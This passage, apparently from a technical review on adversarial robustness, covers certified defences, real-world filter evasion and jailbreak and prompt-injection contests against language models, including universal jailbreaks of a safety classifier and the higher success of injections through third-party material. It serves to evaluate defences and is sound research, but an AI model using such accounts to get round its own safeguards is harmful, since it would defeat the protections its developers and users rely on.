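Research has also moved to harder error targets. When no classifier in the class fits the data perfectly, most TDS guarantees compare the learner with the best classifier for the training and test data combined. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (November 2026) proposes a different benchmark and shows that meeting it is at least as hard as ordinary learning from imperfectly labelled data, which is already slow for flat boundaries.

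*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extended TDS learning to neural networks that predict a number. The algorithm builds a set of features from the training and test inputs together, then checks whether those features vary in the same way in both. It makes no assumption about the test inputs, but it needs a limit on how extreme the test labels can be. It runs in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer of smooth units, provided the training inputs lie within a fixed range and meet a further technical condition.

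Depth is much more expensive. For general networks with t layers and k units in the first hidden layer, the bound on the running time contains the factor

$$2^{\tilde{O}\left(k\sqrt{k}\,2^{t-1}/\epsilon\right)}$$

With ten layers, 100 units and ε = 0.1, the exponent is about five million, ignoring constants and logarithms. A faster algorithm may exist, but for today's image classifiers, the available proofs each cover one trained network and one input.

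## Computed proofs for individual inputs

An attack can miss errors even on a small network. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) argues for proofs using the example of a handwritten eight, where each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network still read the digit correctly after 200 steps of PGD from ten random starts, but an exhaustive search found an allowed change that made the network read it as a two.

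A certificate is a computed proof that no allowed change to one input alters a stated property of one trained network's output. It covers only that input, and a developer who retrains the network must compute it again. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of method. Exact methods always determine whether a harmful change exists, but as of 2019 they had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 internal units. Conservative methods handle larger networks, but they either prove that no harmful change exists or give no answer, so a missing certificate is not evidence that an attack would work.

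### Interval bounds on a network with two neurons

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a conservative method that passes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, and the attacker may change each by 0.1. The network has two neurons, h₁ and h₂, and two class scores:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-0.9),\quad f_A=2h_1,\quad f_B=h_2$$

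For a weighted sum with weights W and constant b, the centre μ and half-width r of the range become

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

The difference x₁ − x₂ has centre 0.4 and half-width 0.2, so h₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 0.9 has centre −0.1 and half-width 0.2, so it lies between −0.3 and 0.1. The neuron turns negative values into zero, so h₂ lies between 0 and 0.1. Class A's score therefore exceeds class B's by at least 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the network classifies every allowed image as A.

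The true minimum lead over all allowed images is 0.4. IBP underestimates it because it combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, and no single image gives both. With a budget of 0.16, IBP's lower bound on the lead is −0.06, so it gives no certificate, even though the true minimum is 0.16. In a deep network, this gap can grow from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

Gowal and colleagues dealt with this by training networks on the bounds themselves. The bounds take about as much computation as running the network twice, so the developer can compute them at every training step, and the network learns weights for which they are tight. They proved that one network classified 92.0% of MNIST test digits correctly under any attack within a budget of 0.3. The figure was 32.0% for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 out of 255, and 6.1% for reduced-size ImageNet pictures at a budget of 1 out of 255.

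### Proofs from noisy copies

Randomised smoothing requires no knowledge of the network's design. The system adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A a lower bound on the probability of the top label, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other label. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed system gives the same answer for every total (L2) change smaller than

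$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, for example 0.5 into 0 and 0.99 into 2.33. If σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, then R is 0.58.

The proof considers what happens when an attacker's change δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. With two classes, the network that suffers most is one whose boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move. Even for that network, the probability of the top label falls only to

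$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half as long as δ is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

The theorem assumes that the bounds on the probabilities are correct. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a developer has to estimate the probabilities from samples, using statistical confidence bounds. *Position* (2025) expresses the radius in terms of such bounds, with α setting the confidence level. If α is the chance that the bounds for an image are wrong, then with α = 0.001, up to about ten of 10,000 certificates could be expected to rest on wrong bounds. Sampling also limits the radius. If all n copies receive the same label, the standard lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n). For 10,000 copies and the same α, this is 0.9993, so R cannot exceed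 about 3.2σ.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5, and for 12% at a radius of 3.0. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 67% at the smaller radius and 44% at the larger one, which needed more noise. These radii are small when an attacker spreads the change over the whole picture. Changing every colour value of a 224-by-224 picture by one level out of 255 makes a total change of 1.5.

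Smoothing works with networks of any size, if the developer has enough computing power to run them thousands of times per image. A newer version uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise from each copy before classification, so the classifier needs no special training. *Beyond Classification* (2025) applies this version to ready-made vision foundation models (large networks trained for general use) and to tasks other than classification. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) obtains tighter certificates by also using a limit on how quickly the classifier's output can change near the image. The aim is to narrow the gap between the robustness researchers can prove and the robustness they observe under attack. That gap was wide in 2022, when Azizmalayeri and colleagues wrote that certified defences could not compete with adversarial training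 at a budget of 8.

### A constant answer can be constantly wrong

A certificate can apply to a wrong answer, as with the mushroom that a network classifies as a 4. If the two-pixel image above is a shop logo and class A is "Stop", the proof is valid but the answer is wrong for every allowed image. Certified accuracy avoids this problem only for familiar test images, because it counts only images with a correct label.

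The same intervals give a more useful certificate. Class A leads by at most 2 × 0.6 − 0 = 1.2, so the network's confidence cannot exceed 1/(1 + e^−1.2), or 77%. If the system rejects anything below 80%, it provably rejects every allowed version of the logo. But if the image were a real stop sign, the same certificate would prove that the system wrongly rejects every allowed version of it. The computation doesn't determine what the image shows, so a person has to know this beforehand.

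### Certified limits on confidence

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, built this second kind of certificate into training. Their method, GOOD, uses IBP to find an upper bound U_kl on the lead of each class k over each class l. For every allowed version x′ of the image,

$$\text{confidence}(x') \le \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-U_{kl}}}$$

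Training lowers a looser version of this bound on a large collection of unrelated images. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way was guaranteed to have a confidence below 22.7% (10% would mean complete uncertainty) at a budget of 0.01.

Bitterwolf and colleagues summarise the certificates for a test set as a guaranteed AUROC. This is the probability that the model's confidence on a random familiar image exceeds the certified upper bound for a random OOD image. The AUROC under the strongest possible attack lies between this figure and the AUROC under the attack the researchers tried.

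For CIFAR-10, GOOD's collection of supposedly unrelated images contained some cats, trucks and other familiar objects, so forcing low confidence on all of them also lowered confidence on real CIFAR-10 images. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore applied the worst-case bound only to the 80% of these images for which it was easiest to meet. They also had to use a fairly shallow network to keep the bounds tight, which limited accuracy.

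ProoD, from Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoids the loss of accuracy by certifying a separate, small network. This network estimates the probability p(i|x) that the image x is in-distribution. An ordinary classifier of any design estimates the class probabilities p(y|x,i), and the system combines the two:

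$$p(y|x)=p(y|x,i)\,p(i|x)+\frac{1}{K}\left(1-p(i|x)\right)$$

where K is the number of classes. Even if an attacker makes the classifier completely certain, the system's confidence cannot exceed

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\max_{x'}p(i|x')+\frac{1}{K}$$

With ten classes, if IBP shows that the small network's estimate stays below 0.2 throughout the budget, the system's confidence stays below 28%.

The table shows accuracy and guaranteed AUROC as percentages. The figures in brackets are the accuracy of an ordinary network from the same study. Budgets are on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.01 is about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255.

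| Method and familiar data | Budget | Accuracy | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD, MNIST | 0.3 | 98.7 (99.4) | Letters 3.3, clothing 78.0, CIFAR-10 99.4 |
| GOOD, SVHN | 0.03 | 96.3 (95.5) | CIFAR-100 97.3, CIFAR-10 98.1, classrooms 98.9 |
| GOOD (80% version), CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 90.1 (90.1) | CIFAR-100 42.3, SVHN 38.0, classrooms 55.2 |
| ProoD, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 95.0 (95.0) | CIFAR-100 46.1, SVHN 53.3, classrooms 58.3 |
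| ProoD, CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 77.2 (77.4) | CIFAR-10 17.3, SVHN 19.7, classrooms 22.5 |
| ProoD, ImageNet animals | 0.01 | 97.3 (96.3) | Flowers 57.5, aircraft 67.4, cars 65.7 |

GOOD's guarantees are excellent when the familiar images are house numbers and the unfamiliar ones are photographs. They are very weak for telling letters from digits, where the guaranteed AUROC was 3.3% and attacks reduced the measured AUROC to 53.8%, so the true worst case could be anywhere between those figures. ProoD's guarantees leave much less doubt. They were within 1.4 percentage points of the results under attack for every OOD source in the main tests, so a stronger attack within this budget could do little more damage.

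On CIFAR-10, ProoD gives about the same guarantees as GOOD with almost no loss of accuracy, but most of these guarantees are close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Ordinary networks have no guarantee, and attacks at this budget reduced their AUROC almost to zero. Meinke and colleagues' main argument for using proofs is that when they attacked two earlier defences, ACET and ATOM, both were far less robust than their published tests had suggested.

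### A guarantee that disappears at the threshold

A deployed detector uses one threshold, but AUROC averages performance over all thresholds. When Meinke and colleagues set ProoD's threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the certificates could not rule out an attacker getting 99.9% to 100% of the OOD images accepted. Actual attacks succeeded on at least 98.7%, so loose bounds were not the cause. To accept nearly all familiar images, the detector has to accept some with fairly low confidence, and an attacker can raise its confidence in almost any OOD image to that level.

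The small certified network has a stronger guarantee on its own at the same threshold. With animals as the familiar data, it provably rejected at least 34.8% of flower pictures under any attack within the budget. But it missed 59.2% of unaltered flower pictures, compared with 18.5% for the complete system. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods they tested, including their own, can give useful bounds on the miss rate.

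### Confidence bounds from smoothing

Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, used smoothing to bound confidence for any classifier. If the smoothed classifier's confidence p in its top class is above one half, then for every total change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p), its confidence is at most

$$p+\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

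This formula proves very little at the noise level they used, σ = 0.12. When p is above about 0.66, the bound exceeds 100%. Below that value, the radius is at most 0.05, which is enough to change a single colour value by 13 levels out of 255. ProoD allows each colour value to change by up to 0.01, which permits a total change of up to 0.55 on a CIFAR-10 image.

Their system, DISTRO, adds a diffusion denoiser to ProoD. Its "guaranteed" AUROC on this measure is 89.0%, averaged over several OOD sources. This figure is not comparable with those in the table, because Franco and colleagues count any radius above zero, and when p is one half or less they give the image a score of 0, as if its confidence were as low as possible. For an OOD image, that score counts in the detector's favour even though the theorem proves nothing about the image. ATOM scored 97.2% on the same measure, but an attack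 with a budget of 0.01 per pixel reduced its AUROC to 44.7%.

DISTRO retains ProoD's guarantee for changes to individual pixels, with an average AUROC of 59.5%. Under attack, its AUROC was 83.2%, compared with 64.2% for ProoD. The denoiser may well have helped, but Franco and colleagues note that its randomness makes standard attacks less effective, so a better attack might narrow the gap.

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, a more recent smoothing method that gives no certificate. ROSS scores 25 noisy copies of an image with an existing detector and takes the median. It then raises the score of images that already look familiar, by a larger amount when the 25 scores agree closely. On CIFAR-10, under attacks on OOD images with a budget of 8/255, the best version of ROSS had an AUROC of 58.8%, compared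 with 17.9% for the same detector without ROSS. At the usual threshold, it still accepted 82.0% of the attacked images as familiar.

These results are for particular attacks, most of them aimed at the underlying detector instead of ROSS itself. Stoica and colleagues also tried an attack that averages over the noise. It was slightly less effective, but they used only five noisy copies. With one underlying detector, raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0.025 to 0.1 improved resistance to strong attacks but lowered the AUROC on unaltered images from 91.2% to 84.7%.

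### Listed images and distant ones

Every figure for GOOD and ProoD comes from certificates for individual test images. Each certificate covers the infinitely many points in a small box around one image. A guaranteed AUROC for classroom photographs is an average over such boxes, so it proves nothing about untested kinds of pictures. Sehwag and colleagues showed how much this can matter by attacking a provably trained MNIST network with adversarially modified photographs.

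ProoD also has a guarantee far from all data, which addresses the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. Meinke and colleagues force all the weights in the small network's last layer to be negative. The signals entering that layer can't be negative, and at least one of them normally grows without limit as an input moves away from the data. The estimate p(i|x) then falls to zero, and the system's confidence falls to 1/K. This doesn't hold in a direction where none of the signals grows, but Meinke and colleagues found no such case when they searched along 100 adversarially chosen directions. GOOD's confidence also stayed low in every direction they tried, but there is no proof that it always does.

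This guarantee and the boxes together leave most valid images uncovered. A developer can cover some of these by computing a certificate for each image as it arrives.

### A margin or a rejection at every input

Global robustness makes a requirement of the whole input space instead of a list of images. Let F(x) be the system's answer, which may be "reject". For every pair of inputs x and x′ no more than ε apart, the system must satisfy

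$$F(x)=F(x')\quad\text{or}\quad F(x)=\text{reject}\quad\text{or}\quad F(x')=\text{reject}$$

A strip of rejected inputs at least ε wide then always separates regions with different labels. The system can therefore reject the ambiguous images that appear as one traffic sign gradually changes into another.

A system can meet this requirement by computing a certificate for each incoming image and rejecting the image unless its label is provably constant within a radius greater than ε/2. If the system accepted two images with different labels no more than ε apart, the image halfway between them would lie within both certified regions and have both labels, which is impossible. With randomised smoothing, this argument holds only if the statistical bounds are correct.

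A method that takes less computation uses a global Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast any class score can change anywhere in the input space. If the system rejects every image on which the top class leads by Lε or less, no two accepted images within ε of each other can have different labels. The developer needs to compute L only once. But Cohen and colleagues note that such bounds tend to be very loose for expressive networks, and a large L makes the system reject images whose labels no perturbation within ε could change.

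A globally robust system can still give wrong answers. For example, a system that labelled every possible image "Stop" would satisfy the definition. Learning theorems like Rejectron's limit wrong answers, but only on average over a batch and under assumptions about the true labels.

The definition also permits the attack on the shop logo. If the system rejects the plain logo but reads a slightly altered one as "Stop", the requirement still holds because one of the two answers is a rejection. No useful system can rule out such changes everywhere, because a stop sign can also be changed gradually into a logo. Developers can forbid them only around images they choose, such as known logos.

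## Attacks on systems in use and public attack contests

A developer who can rule out harmful changes only around chosen images needs some idea of what attackers will send. Records of real evasion and contests in which outsiders attack a released system both help with this. In the records, attackers mostly made large, visible changes or submitted something unlike the training data. Tests that make small pixel changes to familiar images don't cover either kind of attack.

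### A moderation service and a printed sign

In 2019 Sehwag and colleagues also attacked a commercial system, Clarifai's moderation model, which scored pictures for five classes: safe, suggestive, explicit, gore and drugs. They could see only the scores the model returned. They started from ten handwritten digits, ten pictures of clothing and ten noise images, all of which the model classed as safe. They made the model class all 30 as objectionable, with about 3,000 queries on average and a mean confidence of 0.7 in the target class.

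Sehwag and colleagues had in mind an attacker who wants to cause false alarms. Someone with many fake accounts could upload harmless pictures that the model flags, wasting the time of human moderators. False alarms can also happen without an attacker. Sehwag and colleagues mention reports that nudity-detection software being tried out by London's police kept flagging pictures of deserts.

The experiment shows that an outsider could steer a commercial model using starting pictures far from anything it was built to moderate. It does not give a success rate for pictures in general, because the team used only three simple sources. The team also attacked only the model, not a whole moderation service, which might detect thousands of similar queries from one account or take no action on a score of 0.7.

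For the second case, the team printed custom signs like the "Hello, World" disc described earlier. The classifier classified the signs as the attacker's chosen traffic sign 95.2% of the time, over a range of physical conditions. This is evidence about arbitrary inputs, not small changes. The classifier was the researchers' own, and no car acted on its output.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023), a review of supposedly real-world attacks, objects that when academics attack a production system without malice, it is often unclear who else would want to do so. This objection concerns the likelihood of an attack rather than its effectiveness. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that altered photographs can still make current commercial models mistake one public figure for another chosen by the attacker.

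### Explicit pictures that got past the filters

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied advertisers of pornography, gambling and other illicit products who posted explicit pictures on two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, which prohibit such pictures. The pictures had to get past automatic filters while still appealing to viewers and showing a readable contact address.

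The team built a tool that looks for pictures containing text or a QR code, cuts out each person and checks that region separately for explicit content. It found 4,353 images, out of about four million, that at least one of four widely used detectors had missed. The advertisers had added visible noise to 48.9% of them, covered parts of 34.8%, rotated 24.9% and blurred 19.0%. A few had new colours, textures or transparent layers.

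All four detectors missed the same 35.6% of these pictures, and none caught more than 40%. The detectors would catch a larger share of explicit pictures in general, because the study left out any picture that all four caught.

Yuan and colleagues also looked for pictures with nearly invisible changes that defeated every detector, and found none. To check that their tool could find such pictures, they made 200 with a standard gradient attack on one of the detectors, and the tool caught 196. The advertisers therefore probably relied on a fixed set of editing tricks, at least on these two platforms.

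A pixel budget of 8 does not cover most of these edits. The benchmarks of unforeseen attacks come closer, but they apply one type of change at a time. At least 816 of the advertisers' pictures combined three or more types.

The advertisers also repeated whatever worked. In one campaign of 1,325 pictures, 1,238 were variants of the same image, and 251 accounts posted another picture 4,171 times. This resembles the repeated-mistake attack that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. They cite the study as a reason to look beyond small perturbations.

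The study could count only pictures still online when the team collected them. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 accounts involved, so some pictures may have disappeared before the collection.

### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers usually use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company's working phishing detector, a program that spots websites built to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not classify about 9,000 phishing pages with confidence and passed them to human experts. The vast majority were unlike any page in the training data. In the few others that the team examined,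 attackers had used tricks known for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues call the unfamiliar pages "out of distribution", in the looser sense that includes new examples of a known class. The finding still supports testing from unfamiliar starting points. It is weaker evidence about whether attackers use gradients, because a successful gradient attack tends to make a model confident in the wrong answer. A page altered that way could have passed as legitimate without being among the 9,000. The team concede that real attackers may compute gradients and that nobody can yet prove whether they do.

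Their economic argument does not depend on that sample. Facebook's spam detection has four layers, and the first ones block high-volume activity, including attacks that need many queries. The system combines the output of several layers and responds after a delay, so an attacker may not learn what exposed the attempt. Apruzzese and colleagues also quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that optimising an adversarial example takes few resources compared with building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious feature in common.

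In a 2021 contest to evade a hidden phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the winners were the last of the leading teams to submit a solution, and the third-placed team was the first. Query counts therefore miss much of what an attack requires, and researchers seldom measure the rest. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort.

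*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the argument to systems that watch a network for intruders, where an outsider cannot see the model's gradients or easily query it. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues on what real attackers do, but adds no new observations.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) partly answers these critics. An attacker without gradients can try random changes and keep the best one, which is a slower version of the search a gradient attack performs. A laboratory test with gradients can therefore simulate a patient attacker who guesses, provided both can make the same changes. If the test allows only slight changes to pixels but a real attacker can cover half the picture, the test will miss the real attack however good its search is.

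### Phishing pages against seven detectors

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025) report more recent field data in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They collected 451,514 phishing pages reported to an industry group between July 2021 and July 2023. They used these pages to test detectors that compare a page's logo or overall appearance with those of known brands. Six detectors ran on the full collection, and a seventh, slower one ran on a sample of 4,190 pages.

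Even for brands they had learned, and with updated logos, the six detectors missed 33.8% of phishing pages on average. Phishpedia, one of the better ones, caught 88.0% of these pages but only 70.5% of the full collection, which included unfamiliar brands. PhishZoo's 86.3% detection rate on the full collection is misleading because it also flagged 93.9% of legitimate pages.

Ji and colleagues then sorted 6,000 missed pages by hand, 1,000 from each of the six detectors. For the four detectors that rely on logos, between 35% and 76% of the missed pages had a visible difference, such as a missing, recoloured or outdated logo. On the rest, the logo looked much like the real one.

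Some of those lookalikes may result from subtler attacks. In 206 cases Phishpedia located a logo that looked right to a person but rejected the match, and 190 of these had a similarity score between 0.6 and the threshold of 0.83. Ji and colleagues suggest that attackers might be learning to stay just below the threshold. But every rejected match scores below the threshold, and a logo that looks right would normally score fairly close to it, so image compression or a slightly old version of the logo could produce the same pattern.

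The team also made its own altered logos and put them on copies of well-known sites with misspelt web addresses. Phishpedia caught 67.7% of the copies with unaltered logos, 58.8% after optimised pixel changes, 53.0% after visible edits and 11.4% with the logo removed. Visible edits and logo removal lowered detection more than the optimised changes did, though a stronger optimised attack might reverse that order.

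These pages are a biased sample of phishing. Someone had to recognise and report each one, so the most convincing pages may be missing. The team's software could open only 6.1 million of the 15.7 million reported addresses, partly because many sites had already shut down. There is also no sign that the attackers were trying to evade these research detectors, so the misses show how the detectors perform against ordinary phishing rather than against an adversary who has studied them.

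### Bounties and contests on language models

Contests provide something that field records lack, a count of failed attempts. Several have tested the safeguards of language models since 2025.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes a bounty for breaking a prototype filter meant to stop its model Claude from giving dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants had two months to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one technique that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one. The software developer Simon Willison objected that the contest did not count methods that worked on only some of the questions, though these would also have revealed a worrying gap.

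A public challenge followed in February 2025, with eight questions and a time limit of one week. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, four teams won prizes, and one of them passed every level with a universal jailbreak. The two results don't show that the filter had become weaker, because the first contest tested a prototype, while the second asked fewer questions and also paid people who used a different method for each question. Still, a developer who had stopped after the first contest would have reported no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours of attempts.

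*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) each report on a larger contest that tested agents, which are models that can use tools and act for a user. The second contest covered only prompt injection. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest that used purpose-built challenges instead of released products.

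| Contest | Target | Participants | Attempts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounty | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prototype filter | 183 | Over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | Claude with its filter | 339 | Over 300,000 chats | Four winning teams, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Agent contest, 2025 | 22 models | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 successes |
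| Purpose-built contest, September 2025 | 11 challenges | 217 | Not counted here | About 98% solved the first challenge, 34% the last |
| Prompt-injection contest, 2026 | 13 models | 464 | 271,588 chats | 8,648 successes |

In the 2025 agent contest, only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but participants made every model commit every type of violation the organisers targeted. The success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In the 2026 contest, it was 3.2% per chat but 12.8% per formal submission, because participants could practise before they submitted. The organisers also switched off extended reasoning in most of the models to make the comparison fair, so the versions customers use might do better or worse.

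The last challenge in the purpose-built contest defeated two thirds of the active players, but about 74 people still solved it.

It is harder to tell whether the successful inputs were of types that developers had already tested. The 2025 agent contest classified successes by the rule the model broke and by whether the attack came from the user or from third-party material, both well-known routes by then. For breaches of confidentiality, attacks through third-party material succeeded 29.8% of the time and direct attacks 7.8%, so a test limited to the user's own messages would have missed the route that succeeded more often. Attacks from the contest also worked on two models that had not taken part, which means a developer could have found some weaknesses by replaying attacks made on other companies' models. But an attack through a known route can still use a new idea, as the human attackers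 in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues showed, and it is not possible to tell from counts by category how often that happened.

Prizes affect which attacks people report. A reward for a universal jailbreak gives people little reason to report a partial one, and someone with a valuable attack may prefer to use it or sell it. Larger prizes may help. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports a new round with $300,000 for attacks on leading companies' models. Anthropic has tried another remedy in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, which invites reports of universal jailbreaks found on public forums if they concern biological threats. Anthropic can therefore learn of an attack even if its inventor never enters a contest.

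The defence also changes during a continuing programme, because each report gives the developer a chance to repair the filter. Anthropic moved its invitation-only bounty to a new model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes an ongoing search for universal jailbreaks in deployed systems. Suppose 50 of 1,000 attempts succeed before a repair and 9 of 9,000 after it. The overall success rate is about 0.6%, but the old filter let through 5% of attempts and the new one 0.1%. A fall in reports may mean that the filter has improved or that the best attackers have lost interest.

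A test of fixed systems over a short period avoids this problem. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. In July 2026 the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. That figure is an upper limit, since a more skilled attacker might spend less. Such an attacker might also break the other two models, because the test shows only that FAR.AI's own efforts were not enough.

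## What a finite number of tests can show

When every attack in a test fails, as FAR.AI's did against two of its four models, testers can sometimes use statistics to calculate an upper limit on the success rate from the number of failed attempts. The limit applies only to attempts like those in the test.

### The rule of three

Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with the same unknown probability p. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

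$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when no patient in a trial had a particular side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated attacks on language models, gives a slightly higher bound of 3.6% when none of 100 attempts succeeds. That figure matches a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

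After 3,000 failed attempts, the true success rate may be zero, but it could also be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 1,000 further independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

| Failed attempts in the test | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a success in 1,000 more attempts, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Almost 100% |
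| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

To keep the last figure at 1%, a developer needs about 300 failed attempts for every attempt the attacker will make.

The attempts must also be independent. If a tester sends each of 30 prompts 100 times, and success depends mostly on the prompt, the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 3,000, and the bound is about 10% of prompts. The judge may also miss successful attacks. If it notices only half of them, a count of zero gives a bound twice as high.

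### An attacker who chooses other inputs

The rule limits how often the system fails on inputs drawn the way the tester drew them. Let F be the set of inputs that defeat the system, P the tester's distribution and Q the attacker's. The test supports P(F) ≤ 3/n, but Q(F) can still be 100%. The two are linked only if the attacker never uses any input more than K times as often as the tester would, in which case

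$$Q(F) \le \frac{3K}{n}$$

With 3,000 failed attempts, the bound reaches 100% when K is 1,000. An attacker searching for weaknesses will concentrate on inputs the tester would almost never have drawn, so K has no useful limit.

Nasr and colleagues' fixed attack always failed against GPT-5 Mini, for example, but their evolutionary search often succeeded. More runs of the fixed attack would have tightened the bound on that attack's success rate but given no information about the search. An adaptive attacker also learns from each failure, so its chance of success can rise with each attempt, and the formula for 1,000 independent attempts no longer applies.

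### The argument from software reliability

Engineers met a similar limit in ordinary software long before anyone attacked neural networks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. They asked what a tester can conclude from t₀ hours without a failure. For a tester who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability of a further t hours without failure is

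$$R(t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

The chance of lasting as long again is therefore one half. A tester who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first observe a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. By the same calculation, after 3,000 failed attacks there is a 25% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 will succeed. This is lower than the 63% above because it averages over all possible success rates, while the 63% assumes the highest rate consistent with the test results.

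A tester can reach a stronger conclusion by starting with a stronger belief, but most of the confidence then comes from that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester who runs a program for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the median time to the next failure is a million hours must have believed roughly that before testing.

Finding and repairing faults helps less and less over time. In data from a command and control system, a 3.7-fold improvement in the estimated time between failures took nearly 12 times as much testing in total, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so earlier test results do not fully apply to the repaired program. The same is true when a developer changes a filter after each reported jailbreak.

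All of this assumes that the test cases resemble the inputs in real use. Littlewood and Strigini note that this is not always easy to achieve, and they were not considering users who search for failures on purpose.

### Forecasts from the number of attempts

A test in which some attacks succeed gives more information than one in which none do. Researchers have used such results to forecast what happens when an attacker keeps sending a language model varied versions of a forbidden request. If request i succeeds with probability pᵢ on each attempt, it succeeds within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ, so the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with k.

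The average over many requests behaves differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined the average success rate S(k), which for several leading models followed

$$-\ln S(k) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

They proved that, under mild conditions, this power law appears exactly when the number of requests with very small pᵢ also follows a power law. The easy requests succeed early, and a few very resistant ones then determine the rest of the curve. Llama 3 8B did not follow the law because every request in the set succeeded within the attempts allowed, leaving no resistant group.

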